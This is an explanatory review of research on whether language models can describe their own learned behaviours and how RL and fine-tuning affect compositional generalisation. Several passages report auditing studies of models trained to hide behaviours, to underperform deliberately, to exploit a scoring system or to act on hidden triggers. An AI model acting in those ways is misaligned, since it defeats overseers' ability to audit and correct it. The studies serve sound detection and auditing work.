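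Reinforcement learning can't reward a reason that the model never gives in its attempts, which may explain why the model never began to cite nationality. A chat model may also have learned earlier that it shouldn't openly discriminate by nationality. The researchers therefore tried more acceptable criteria, including education and occupation. The model learned almost all of them but still didn't mention most of them often, and how often it mentioned them changed only modestly during training. These results are less certain because another language model judged whether each explanation used the criterion.

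The model's recommendations mostly followed its written reasons, which already favoured one outcome because of the applicant's nationality. The researchers took 1,200 answers that didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning, and had the model make a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. When the researchers let the model add to the old reasoning, as a commenter had suggested, the figure fell to 75%. It fell to about 37% when they deleted the second half of the reasoning and had the model rewrite it.

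Another commenter thought the result unsurprising because models lack "conscious access" to the skills and knowledge behind their predictions. Someone replied by citing the work of Betley and colleagues, and the commenter conceded that the claim was somewhat overstated for these simple scenarios. They disagreed partly because the two studies used different tests. The loan study checked the reasons a model gave for individual decisions, while Betley and colleagues asked models directly about their general behaviour. A model could fail the loan test and still answer correctly when asked whether it favoured Canadians.

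The same commenter offered a simpler explanation for the model that reported writing insecure code. Perhaps the model already had an internal signal for unsafe code and could mention it, and fine-tuning merely switched the signal on permanently. There is probably no equally simple signal for favouring Canadians.

### One added direction

Later experiments support much of this explanation. At each token, a layer produces a list of numbers, h, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers can steer the model by adding the same list of numbers, v, each time:

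$$h_{\text{new}} = h + v$$

The list v is called a steering vector, and it moves h in a fixed direction. As a simplification, suppose that the score for each possible answer is the product of h with another list, u. The new score is then

$$u \cdot h_{\text{new}} = u \cdot h + u \cdot v$$

If u · v is positive both for choosing a gamble and for stating "I prefer risk", one added direction makes both more likely. The model can then describe its choices correctly without observing any of them. Real networks process h further before producing an answer, but a similar effect is possible.

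In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in Gemma 3 12B. They fine-tuned the model with adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original weights unchanged. For the risk, city and function tasks, they measured what a single-layer adapter added to the model's internal numbers as the model processed a training example and an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions almost always lay along the same line, although an adapter could have responded to each text differently.

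They then trained steering vectors directly, without the adapters. They added the vector just before the answer in the risk task, and only at the code name in the city and function tasks. These vectors worked at least as well as the adapters when the model had to describe its risk preference, identify a city or define a function. For a model trained to choose safe options, the direction extracted from the adapter was closest to words such as "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages, though the ten closest words also included the unrelated "clarinet".

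Wang and colleagues propose that the model already represents the relevant concept and has mechanisms that use it for many tasks, so fine-tuning only has to activate it. If City 50337 activates what the model knows about Paris, the model can use that knowledge to answer questions about the city's country and food. However, the vectors for functions had little in common with a direction calculated from the real concept, and repeated training runs produced quite different vectors. Several directions must therefore be able to produce the same description, and the researchers couldn't identify a single stored concept that all of them activated.

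Bozoukov and colleagues found similar results for insecure code and Make Me Say. Their smallest adapter changes one layer along a single direction, but the size of the change depends on the input. They also extracted a fixed direction from this adapter and trained a second fixed direction directly. The next table gives the percentage of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

| What the researchers added to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
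|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapters in every layer | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| Smallest adapter in one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Fixed direction extracted from the small adapter | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
| Fixed direction trained directly | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

The directions for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated. When Bozoukov and colleagues used one in place of the other, only 10–22% of answers were correct. They suggest that the model may be adopting a separate persona for each task instead of developing general self-awareness. But this result doesn't rule out a single general mechanism for describing behaviours, because different behaviours would probably need different directions even if one mechanism described them all.

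Whether this counts as access depends partly on the question asked. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, imagines stimulating neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" as usual and then complete the sentence with "love", without having recognised anything about its state. A model that training has pushed towards risk could answer "risk" in the same way when asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The answer would be correct and would depend on what training changed, but the model might be expressing the tendency without knowing about it.

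This objection is weaker for cities and functions. A model that can define a hidden function, invert it and identify its type of output can use what it learned for several purposes. That is useful access, however many directions supplied it. But much of this ability came from pretraining, which gave the model concepts such as division and Paris that it could already use flexibly. The single-direction explanation therefore predicts that reports will be worse when a learned rule matches no familiar concept. The models' difficulty with more complex functions fits this prediction. So does a result from Wang and colleagues, who trained models to take risks only when a particular trigger appeared. The models learned the behaviour, but neither adapters nor steering vectors enabled them to report the trigger.

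### Preferences without a familiar concept

Atkinson and colleagues tested rules that are unlikely to match a single familiar concept. They gave each of 100 fictional characters random preferences about one kind of object, such as Prometheus's preferences about hotels. Each object had five attributes, and each preference was a weight between −100 and 100. A character's liking for object x was

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i z_i$$

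Here p_i is the character's weight for attribute i, and z_i is the attribute's value on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there are only two attributes, and Prometheus has a weight of −100 for noise and 50 for room size. A quiet hotel with small rooms (noise 0.2, size 0.3) scores −20 + 15 = −5. A noisy hotel with large rooms (noise 0.6, size 0.9) scores −60 + 45 = −15, so Prometheus prefers the quiet hotel.

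The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models only on choices between two objects. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state the five weights. They also used each model's choices to estimate the weights it was actually using, and measured how closely its stated weights correlated with these estimates. A correlation of 1 means the stated weights match the estimates perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

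| Training updates (32-billion-weight model) | Correlation of choices with the intended weights | Correlation of reports with the model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model was never trained to report how it was choosing, but it learned to do so accurately, long after it had learned to choose well. One constant direction can't explain the later reports, because each character had different preferences. An adapter would have to add something different for each character, much as Wang and colleagues added vectors at particular code names.

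Smaller Qwen3 models learned to make almost equally good choices but didn't develop accurate reports. Two of them gave reports that correlated negatively with their choices, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Of the two Gemma 4 models compared, only the larger one developed accurate reports.

The difference seems to depend partly on where training stores the preferences. The researchers removed the adapter's weights layer by layer and found that the preferences lay five or six layers earlier in the version with accurate reports. They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model that normally couldn't report its preferences, and its reports became much more accurate. They suspect that the preferences have to be available early enough for existing mechanisms to turn them into words. Dai and colleagues' experiments on combining facts similarly suggested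 that knowledge can be present but in the wrong layers.

An accurate report could still come from a different source than the model's choices do. To check this, Atkinson and colleagues trained pairs of small adapters, one on the version of the model with accurate reports and the other on the earlier version. They measured how important each part of an adapter was for making choices and for reporting preferences. The average similarity between these two patterns of importance was 0.34 in the 32 accurate adapters and 0.08 in the 32 inaccurate ones. When the reports were accurate, the parts most important for one task also reproduced more of the adapter's effect on the other task.

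This is better evidence of access than a correct description alone, because it suggests that the choices and reports draw on some of the same learned information. However, the two groups' scores overlapped, so a single model's score can't reliably show which group it belongs to. The preferences were also simple weighted sums, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of goals or procedures.

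### Training a model to describe its training

If a model has learned a behaviour but can't describe it, more training may help. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on known behaviours. Some mentioned tidal pools in every conversation, for example, and others introduced errors only when a user asked them to correct spelling. The researchers then trained one further adapter to work with all of these copies:

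1. They took a copy with a known behaviour and attached the new adapter.
2. They asked a general question, such as whether the model had unusual characteristics that appeared only with certain prompts.
3. They changed the adapter's weights to make a correct description more probable, and left the copy's own weights unchanged.
4. They repeated this across the other copies, so that the adapter couldn't succeed by learning one description.
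5. They used preference tuning to favour accurate descriptions over plausible but false ones.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to admit them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent made at least one correct guess in 59% of investigations when it used the introspection adapter, and in 53% when it used the next-best tool. The adapter itself produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

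In another test, the researchers used a model that had learned 52 ways of exploiting flaws in a scoring system. The model reported 2 of these behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it, but its answers never mentioned their shared goal of getting high scores from that system. The adapter also exposed models that answered harmful requests in code, though its descriptions didn't mention the code. The adapter could therefore reveal parts of what training taught without recovering the whole rule.

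Larger models benefited more from the adapter. On new examples of familiar kinds of behaviour, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights gave correct descriptions 37.7% of the time with the adapter, and one with 14 billion did so 77.3% of the time. Without the adapter, the proportion stayed below 10% at every size.

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mainly brings out information the model already has. A very small adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance on Qwen3-14B, and one fixed direction raised the proportion of correct descriptions to 2.38 times the baseline. Additions this small have little room to store descriptions of many behaviours, so most of the relevant information must come from the fine-tuned model.

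They also examined a model trained to add a caution label to each sentence, listing hazards and protective equipment. They decoded word predictions directly from its intermediate layers, as other researchers had decoded moves from a chess network's layers. When they asked the model to describe itself, words related to the behaviour appeared in the middle layers but faded before the output. With the adapter, those words were more prominent and reached the final layer.

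This supports the idea that a model can contain information it can't normally report. It doesn't show that the model already contained a ready-made description. Words about hazards might reflect a tendency to write a caution label, which the adapter learned to turn into a statement about the model's behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues also leave open whether their method produces introspection in the strict sense of access to facts that the model couldn't have derived from its training data.

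The adapter also describes behaviours that a model doesn't have. It tends to describe those in its own training set, especially when the researchers attach it to the original model. When they tested two models that deliberately underperformed, 33.0% of the adapter's answers described deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of its answers about similar models that didn't underperform. A developer can use its descriptions as leads, but would need to confirm them by testing the model's behaviour.

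### Detecting a current state

Lindsey's experiments concern a model's internal state as it answers. In a method he calls concept injection, he recorded the difference between a model's internal numbers for text in capital letters and for ordinary text, then added it to the model's internal numbers while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In one trial, the model reported an unexpected thought before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

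Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and to draw on that state internally rather than through the model's own earlier text. The model must also recognise the state as a state, which takes more than being pushed towards the word "love". Lindsey injected a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an unexpected thought. A correct "yes" is some evidence of such recognition, because the injected concept alone doesn't supply that answer. But Lindsey didn't identify the recognition inside the model, and the model failed more often than it succeeded.

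A model that can detect a concept researchers have just injected may still be unable to describe a rule it learned months earlier. Even if it can describe that rule, it may be unable to follow its own computation. For example, Claude's explanation of how it does addition doesn't match the method it actually uses. But these abilities may overlap. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* points out that a model can sometimes describe a learned tendency after fine-tuning has added only one fixed vector to its internal numbers, which is much the same kind of change as concept injection.

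## Generalising to unseen problem types

Only tests on new problems can show how far a model's learning generalises. But a problem can be new in several ways, and success on one kind of new problem is weak evidence of success on the others.

### A ladder of novelty

Suppose a developer trains a model on two invented operations. Glim doubles the first number and adds the second, and trab gives the remainder after dividing a number by 7, so trab 20 is 6. The training text never has more than three glims in a row and never uses glim and trab together.

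| Kind of novelty | Test problem | Answer | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instance | 8 glim 4 | 20 | Apply glim to a pair of numbers that was not in training |
| Longer instance | Start with 1 and apply "glim 1" ten times | 2,047 | Repeat a trained skill more often than in training |
| New combination | trab (8 glim 4) | 6 | Pass the result of one trained skill to another |
| Untrained skill | How many pairs of positive whole numbers have a glim of 100? | 49 | Find a method other than calculating glims |

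For the last problem, the model could use its trained skill to check thousands of pairs one at a time. A better method is to solve the rule for the second number. If the first number is a, the second must be 100 − 2a, which is positive for every a from 1 to 49. A model that learned algebra in pretraining already has this method, so the problem is on the top rung only for a model that didn't.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a mathematics benchmark, *OMEGA*, around a similar ladder, using three terms adapted from Margaret Boden's work on creativity. Exploratory generalisation, which covers the first two rungs, means applying a known skill to more complex problems of the same kind. Compositional generalisation means combining skills that the model learned separately. Transformative generalisation means replacing a familiar approach with an unfamiliar one that works better. Programs generate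 matching training and test problems in areas such as geometry, number theory and logic, so the researchers can control which kind of generalisation each test requires.

The leading models of the time became much less accurate as the problems grew more complex. Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen models on the training problems. Exploratory generalisation improved notably, compositional generalisation only a little, and transformative generalisation hardly at all.

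### Learning from combinations

Studies from 2026 suggest that the weak result for composition depends on how the model is trained. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 24 functions that change a string of letters. The prompt named each function but never defined it, so the model had to learn what each one did from training. They also varied which earlier outputs each function received. For instance, the third function might act on the first function's output alone, or on the first two outputs joined together.

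The model first imitated correct written solutions in supervised fine-tuning. It then attempted each problem 16 times in reinforcement learning and received a reward only when the final string was correct. Both stages of the main experiment used only three-step problems. The researchers then tested the model on single functions and on combinations of two to eight steps that had appeared in neither stage.

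Adding reinforcement learning raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7 points, although the model had never practised them individually. It raised accuracy on the unseen combinations by 40.3 points on average, but by much less on combinations from the training set, which the model could already solve after imitation. So reinforcement learning mainly helped the model reuse its skills in new arrangements.

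One model in this comparison had one stage of training and the other had two, so some of the gain could come from extra practice of any kind. To control for this, Kong and colleagues gave copies of one fine-tuned model 300 updates of reinforcement learning, each on different material, and tested them on unseen four-step combinations. The original model scored 4.8%. Practice on single functions raised this to 14.8%, while the same number of updates on three-step combinations raised it to 42.6%.

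They also removed eight of the 24 functions from the reinforcement learning stage. Accuracy fell on problems that used those functions. Practising the functions one at a time didn't restore accuracy on longer combinations, but practising combinations that contained them did. The same was true of the ways of passing earlier results to later steps, so a model apparently has to learn how to connect steps as well as how to carry them out.

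Kong and colleagues explain this with the idea of a local witness. A model should be able to solve a new combination if its training included every connection the combination requires, even if no single training problem contained them all. In the example above, a model that has never passed the result of a glim to trab lacks a witness for that connection, but a model that has done so in short problems should manage it in longer ones. Their proof depends on strong assumptions about how solutions are built, such as that each skill leaves a recognisable sign in the text, so the experiments are better evidence that the idea applies to language models.

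### Why single skills don't add up

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same imbalance in tasks using data structures, including lists, search trees and heaps. In a single-step task, the model might have to insert 9 after the first number in the list 5, 8, 2. In a composed task, it would carry out a series of insertions and deletions and give only the final list. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single-step tasks and another on composed tasks, with the same number of updates for each.

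The copy trained only on single steps got better at them but often did little better than the original model on composed tasks. The copy trained on composed tasks got better at those and did about as well as the first copy on single steps. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern when the tasks mixed insertions with deletions.

The gap was widest when a task divided into branches. To build a segment tree, a model repeatedly splits a list in half, summarises each part, and merges the summaries. All versions of the model were almost perfect at the separate steps. After training on those steps alone, accuracy on the whole task quickly fell to nearly zero as the lists got longer. Training on whole trees helped a lot, although accuracy still dropped sharply with length. The model could write down its intermediate results in these tasks, unlike in two-hop factual questions answered in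 a single forward pass, but it had difficulty finding and combining the right ones.

Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate. He and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that a composed task fails:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le C_T \, \varepsilon$$

Here ε is the error rate on single-step training problems, T is the number of steps in the composed task, and C_T measures how well the training problems cover the situations that arise during those steps. Suppose the error rate is 1% and the task has 30 steps. If training covers the situations in exactly the proportions in which they arise, C_T is 30 and the model fails the task at most 30% of the time. If one situation is five times rarer in training than in the task, C_T rises to at least 150. The upper limit on the failure rate is then above 100%, so it provides no guarantee. A model can therefore do very well on a test of single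 skills and still fail at combining them, because the test rarely includes the situations that arise when skills are combined.

The compositional tests in *OMEGA* combine skills that the model learned in isolation. Kong and colleagues and He and colleagues both found that teaching skills in isolation is the less effective way to prepare a model for combining them, which helps explain the weak compositional result in *OMEGA*. Correct steps weren't enough for Patel's puzzle-solving model either, because it lost track of the search.

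He and colleagues then tested two kinds of change that involve more than length. In the first, they kept the task the same but changed its structure, making search trees more lopsided or more balanced than those in training and giving networks more or fewer connections. The model trained on composed tasks beat the original in every case, though by a smaller margin on lopsided trees and sparse networks.

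The second kind of test needed a skill that the reinforcement learning hadn't covered. A model trained to build ordinary search trees, which sort single numbers, had to build trees that sort points on a plane by alternating between the two coordinates. Another test presented a familiar tree problem as patients booking clinic appointments, so the model had to recognise the problem before solving it. The gains over the original model were small. Training directly on the two tasks involving points on a plane helped much more, so the model could learn the missing skill but didn't work it out from the skills it had.

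### Imitation and reward

When He and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions generated by a program, the model did well on problems of the trained length but much worse on longer ones. Reinforcement learning generalised better to longer problems. This may be because a fine-tuned model learns from solutions that always follow the same template, while a model in reinforcement learning trains on text it generates, including whatever states its own tendencies lead to.

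*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with SFT followed by reinforcement learning (RL), using a simple reward for a correct answer, on four established tests of composition. In one, SCAN, the model translates commands into actions, so "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. The others turn English sentences or questions into formal expressions. In every test, the model had seen all the parts and rules in training but not the combinations it was tested on. The next table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for each method.

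| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT then RL | Qwen-2.5-7B, SFT | Qwen-2.5-7B, SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GeoQuery, longer outputs | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| CFQ, average of three versions | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

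Reinforcement learning helped every time, but by 1 to 7 points rather than 40. Fu and Liu also tried a reward that gave partial credit for using the right parts and structure. It raised Llama's score on the longer SCAN outputs to 23.4% but made little difference elsewhere, and every model still failed on more than three quarters of the longer commands.

Differences between the studies could explain Fu and Liu's smaller gains. They trained their models to output the answer directly, while Kong and colleagues' model wrote out its reasoning first and could use each intermediate string in the next step. Fu and Liu's models also started at around 80% on several tests, which left less room for improvement. The 40-point figure therefore comes from one favourable setup and shouldn't be taken as the usual advantage of reinforcement learning.

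Fu and Liu counted how often three-token fragments of the models' wrong answers had appeared in the training outputs, excluding fragments that belonged in the right answer. The fine-tuned models' mistakes contained more of the common fragments, so when these models failed, they tended to reproduce patterns common in their training outputs. Reinforcement learning weakened that tendency.

Imitation is still necessary. Fu and Liu found that reinforcement learning was unstable without it, because the models rarely produced an answer worth rewarding. Kong and colleagues excluded four functions from the imitation stage but included them in reinforcement learning. The final accuracy on unseen three-step combinations was 36%, compared with 55% when imitation covered every function. Both models scored at least 96% on combinations from the training set, so testing only on those would not have revealed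 this gap. In a separate experiment, the model generalised best when imitation and reinforcement learning used entirely different combinations of the same functions.

### Larger models and less artificial tasks

The models in these experiments had 4 to 8 billion weights, and most of the tasks came from simple generators. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, used models with 14 billion weights and tested them on ordinary benchmarks. They began with 300 small reasoning tasks, each with a program that computes the right answer. When one task's output was the right type of input for another, software joined the two automatically, and it could add more tasks to the result in the same way.

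In some of the composed problems, the model had to carry out the tasks in order or solve several separate tasks at once. In others, it was given the starting point and the result and had to find the right order of the tasks, sometimes with irrelevant tasks mixed in. After reinforcement learning, the researchers tested the models on six benchmarks not used for training, covering programming, competition mathematics, puzzles, instruction following and long documents.

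| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.2 | 58.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on single tasks | 48.8 | 60.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on composed tasks | 51.3 | 61.1 |

Composed tasks added 3.1 and 2.3 points to the average score, more than single tasks did with the same amount of training. In a smaller model with 4 billion weights, composing 50 of the tasks gave a slightly higher average (50.8) than training on all 300 separately (50.4). Rewards during training rose faster with single tasks, but the benchmark scores soon stopped improving.

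This is useful evidence that practice at combining skills carries over to material that looks quite different. However, differences of a point or two could partly reflect chance variation between training runs, which repeated tests of the same trained model don't measure. The benchmarks also don't show that the models solved new types of problem. Both models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, so composed practice may have helped them use familiar methods more reliably.

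The other evidence from realistic tasks is more limited. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on either 300 requests that each required one call to a software tool or 300 that each required several. Again, training on single calls carried over poorly to multiple calls, while training on multiple calls worked for both.

Kong and colleagues compared solutions to 643 mathematics problems from two released models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which they treated as examples of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The second model used a greater variety of short sequences of steps, as one would expect if it were recombining skills more freely. But the models' training may also differ in other ways, and a model that writes longer solutions will produce more combinations anyway.

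None of these studies includes a controlled experiment on a model of the largest size. The largest commercial models' scores on new benchmarks are relevant, but they can't replace such an experiment because outsiders don't know which skills those models were trained on.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Since reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model itself produces, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Researchers test this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem has an independent probability p of success, then

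$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has six easy problems and four hard ones. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves each easy problem on 30% of attempts and each hard one on 2%. Afterwards, it solves each easy problem on 90% of attempts and never solves a hard one.

| Attempts per problem | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 54.0% |
| 10 | 65.6% | 60.0% |
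| 100 | 94.7% | 60.0% |

The trained model is the better choice for a user who wants one good answer, but the original model can solve more of the problems, given enough attempts and some way to recognise a correct answer.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given a few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On this evidence, the base models could already solve the problems that the trained models solved, and training made success more likely while narrowing the range of problems the models could solve. Fu and Liu also found that the lead from reinforcement learning shrank with more attempts, although they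 compared it with fine-tuning rather than with a base model. On the longer SCAN commands, the simple reward gave Llama a lead of 7.5 points with one attempt, 0.4 with five and 0.04 with ten.

Hong, Yu and Pan (2026), in *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search*, propose a mechanism for the narrowing. The probabilities of all possible solutions have to add up to 1, so when training makes the rewarded solutions more likely, the rest must become less likely. In their simplified model, a correct solution that doesn't appear among the sampled attempts changes as follows:

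$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1+\alpha}$$

Here π is the solution's probability, and α is larger when the rewarded solutions are more common and the reward has more effect. If α were 0.004 at every update, the solution would have about 30% of its original probability after 300 updates. It would then be even less likely to appear in a sample and earn a reward.

They checked this by training Qwen-2.5-7B for 300 updates on a fixed set of 64 solutions per problem from MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. The two most likely correct solutions to each problem became about 1.6 times as likely, while the two least likely correct solutions fell to about 0.3 times their original probability. On the hardest problems, where at most two of the 64 solutions were correct, the correct solutions fell to about 0.4 times their original probability.

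However, these figures are for exact texts, and a model can become less likely to produce a particular wording while becoming more likely to use the same method in different words. Ordinary reinforcement learning also generates new attempts as the model changes, which a fixed set doesn't allow. And the formula assumes that rewarding one solution doesn't make any other more likely, although solutions to different problems often share steps.

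*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argued that earlier experiments stopped too soon. The researchers trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wider variety of tasks. To keep it from settling on a few kinds of answer, they limited how far it could move from a reference version of itself, and periodically updated that reference to a more recent version. They report that the trained model outperformed the starting model over a wide range of k, including on some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. How much the model improved depended on how well the starting model did on a task and how long training lasted.

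A correct final answer doesn't show how a model reached it, and lucky guesses become a serious problem when k is large. Someone guessing at random among 1,000 possible answers has about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (ICLR 2026), Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues therefore examined the reasoning as well as the answers. They sampled 256 solutions to each problem from several models, grouped solutions with similar text, and counted the groups. The next table gives the average number of groups for models with 1.5 billion weights on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

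| Training after the base model | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, incorrect | AIME 2025, correct | AIME 2025, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 97.1 |
| RL only | 3.3 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 41.1 |
| SFT only | 22.2 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 67.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 22.5 | 22.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 |

Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the variety of incorrect solutions, partly because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong solutions to group. Although a more accurate model produces more correct solutions overall, their variety usually fell too, which fits Yue and colleagues' account. Fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model instead increased the number of different correct solutions several times over.

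The model from *ProRL*, in the last row of the table, had about as many kinds of correct solution on AIME 2024 as the fine-tuned model it started from, and half as many on AIME 2025. By this measure, prolonged training didn't widen its range on competition mathematics. But the strongest evidence in *ProRL* comes from tasks that the starting model never solved, which the AIME counts don't cover. The solutions were also grouped by comparing strings of characters, so two groups may contain the same method in different words.

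Matsutani and colleagues also divided the solutions into sentences, grouped sentences with similar meanings, and traced how the models moved from one group to the next. Reinforcement learning concentrated more of the reasoning in a few kinds of step, while fine-tuning spread it over more kinds. The reinforcement learning result seems to conflict with Kong and colleagues' finding that a model trained this way used a greater variety of short sequences. Matsutani and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point because they compared several sets of models on both mathematics and programming, but neither study controlled how all its models were trained.

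Much of the dispute depends on whether an "ability" means carrying out a step or solving a whole problem. Suppose a model gets each step right 30% of the time. It will solve a three-step problem on 2.7% of attempts, often enough for reinforcement learning to reward. It will solve an eight-step problem about once in 15,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost always all fail. If practice on three-step problems raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve eight-step problems 66% of the time. Training has only made existing steps more reliable, but the model can now solve problems it almost never solved before.

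Kong and colleagues' results on longer combinations fit this description. Their theory also requires the model to produce a useful step at least occasionally before reinforcement learning can strengthen it. Neither their experiments nor *ProRL* shows reinforcement learning producing a step that the model had no chance of producing beforehand. On the ladder of novelty, this means reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's performance on longer instances and new combinations. An untrained skill is harder, because the model has to produce it by chance before training can reward it.

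### How to tell that a problem type is new

A test of generalisation is valid only if the model hasn't already learned to solve that type of problem in training. Researchers call it contamination when the training data include test material. Checking public training data for copies of a problem is fairly easy, but checking for other problems that teach the same method is much harder.

The studies above mostly control what a model practised after pretraining, so they show how it extends recent practice but can't establish that a skill is absent from everything it has learned. He and colleagues' "unseen" skills were absent from their reinforcement learning, but trees that sort points on a plane are standard in computer science, and Qwen3 had probably seen descriptions of them in pretraining. Fu and Liu kept their test combinations out of fine-tuning, but SCAN has been public since 2018. Kong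 and colleagues gave their functions uninformative names so that a model couldn't recognise them by name, but the underlying string operations may still be familiar.

Evaluators often test a model on problems written after its training data were collected. This rules out memorised answers if the problems are original, but they may still be of a familiar type, solvable by methods the model saw in training. A new competition problem, for example, may combine a theorem and a trick that thousands of earlier problems also used.

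Testers can also check whether a model saw a question in training by giving it the first half. If the model completes the second half word for word, it has probably seen the question. But a model that can't do this may still have learned from a paraphrase, a translation or a worked solution. It may also have memorised text that a particular prompt doesn't bring out, as the experiments on recall showed.

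Contamination also affects the dispute about reinforcement learning. A base model that solves a hard problem once in 256 attempts may be reasoning to the answer or recalling a solution that it can rarely retrieve. Training that raises its success rate could therefore be improving recall, as it may have in Ma and Hewitt's experiment. So an improvement over the same starting model can still reflect contamination, though it is less vulnerable to it than a high score alone.

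Open training data allow better checks because anyone can search them for a particular problem, as with the published data for Olmo 3. Searching for a method is harder because texts can teach the same procedure in different words, numbers and notation. The kind of influence analysis Ruis and colleagues used can find such texts, but they could apply it to only a small sample of the training data.

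Training a network from scratch gives the most certainty, because the researchers choose all of its training data. They can leave out one skill, train an otherwise identical network that includes it, and compare the two on the same test. Networks trained this way have been small, and they lack the broad knowledge that might help a large model work out a missing skill. With a large model, researchers can instead invent a task and vary how much relevant practice the model gets, as Kong and colleagues did when they removed functions from each stage of training. If accuracy falls steeply as researchers reduce the practice, the model was depending on that practice. If accuracy hardly falls, the model may have worked out the skill for itself or learned it in pretraining, and the test can't show which.

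## Whether limited access implies limited generalisation

Outsiders rarely know what the largest models were trained on, which makes the models' scores on new problems hard to interpret. We could avoid this difficulty by using an argument about how training works to predict, before any testing, where a model will fail.

1. Training does much of the work of discovering solutions, so the model can later produce them with little computation.
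2. The weights keep the results of that work but not the process of discovery.
3. To solve a problem of an unseen type, a model needs either a process of discovery or the ability to recombine its stored results freely.
4. Models have neither to a sufficient degree.
5. A model's competence therefore ends near the types of problem it was trained on.

The word "sufficient" allows two conclusions. The strong one is that training doesn't transfer to new types at all, so a model does no better than guessing on them, however many attempts it has. The weak one is that training does transfer, but less reliably than to familiar types, so the model needs more attempts per solution. One clear success on a new type would refute the strong conclusion. Testing the weak one requires comparing success rates on new and familiar types.

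To recombine stored results, a model must be able to use them, but it doesn't have to be able to describe them. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it added 36 and 59, and native speakers can't state the grammar they apply to sentences they have never heard, but neither failure supports the argument that limited access implies limited generalisation. Models that recall two facts but can't combine them support it better.

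### Two processes of discovery

Few people would dispute that much of the work behind a model's abilities happens before it is used. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network could play well without searching because it was trained on move evaluations that Stockfish had produced by searching. With language models, much of the discovery happened before training, when people worked out the ideas that they later wrote down. The model therefore has no record of the failed attempts made during training, and little record of those made by people, who leave most of them out of their writing.

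What authors leave out of their writing is central to a debate between the researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski about how soon AI could match human intelligence in general. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen points out that nearly all mathematicians, with exceptions such as Pólya, Hadamard and Gromov, publish results without describing how they thought of them. A finished proof omits the false starts and the many small ideas that its author tried and dropped, and most authors couldn't reconstruct these even if they wanted to. He concludes that "the discovery process isn't trained".

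This is plausible for published mathematics. Other text, such as forum threads in which people debug a program together, does record some failed attempts, but even these threads leave out most of what the participants thought.

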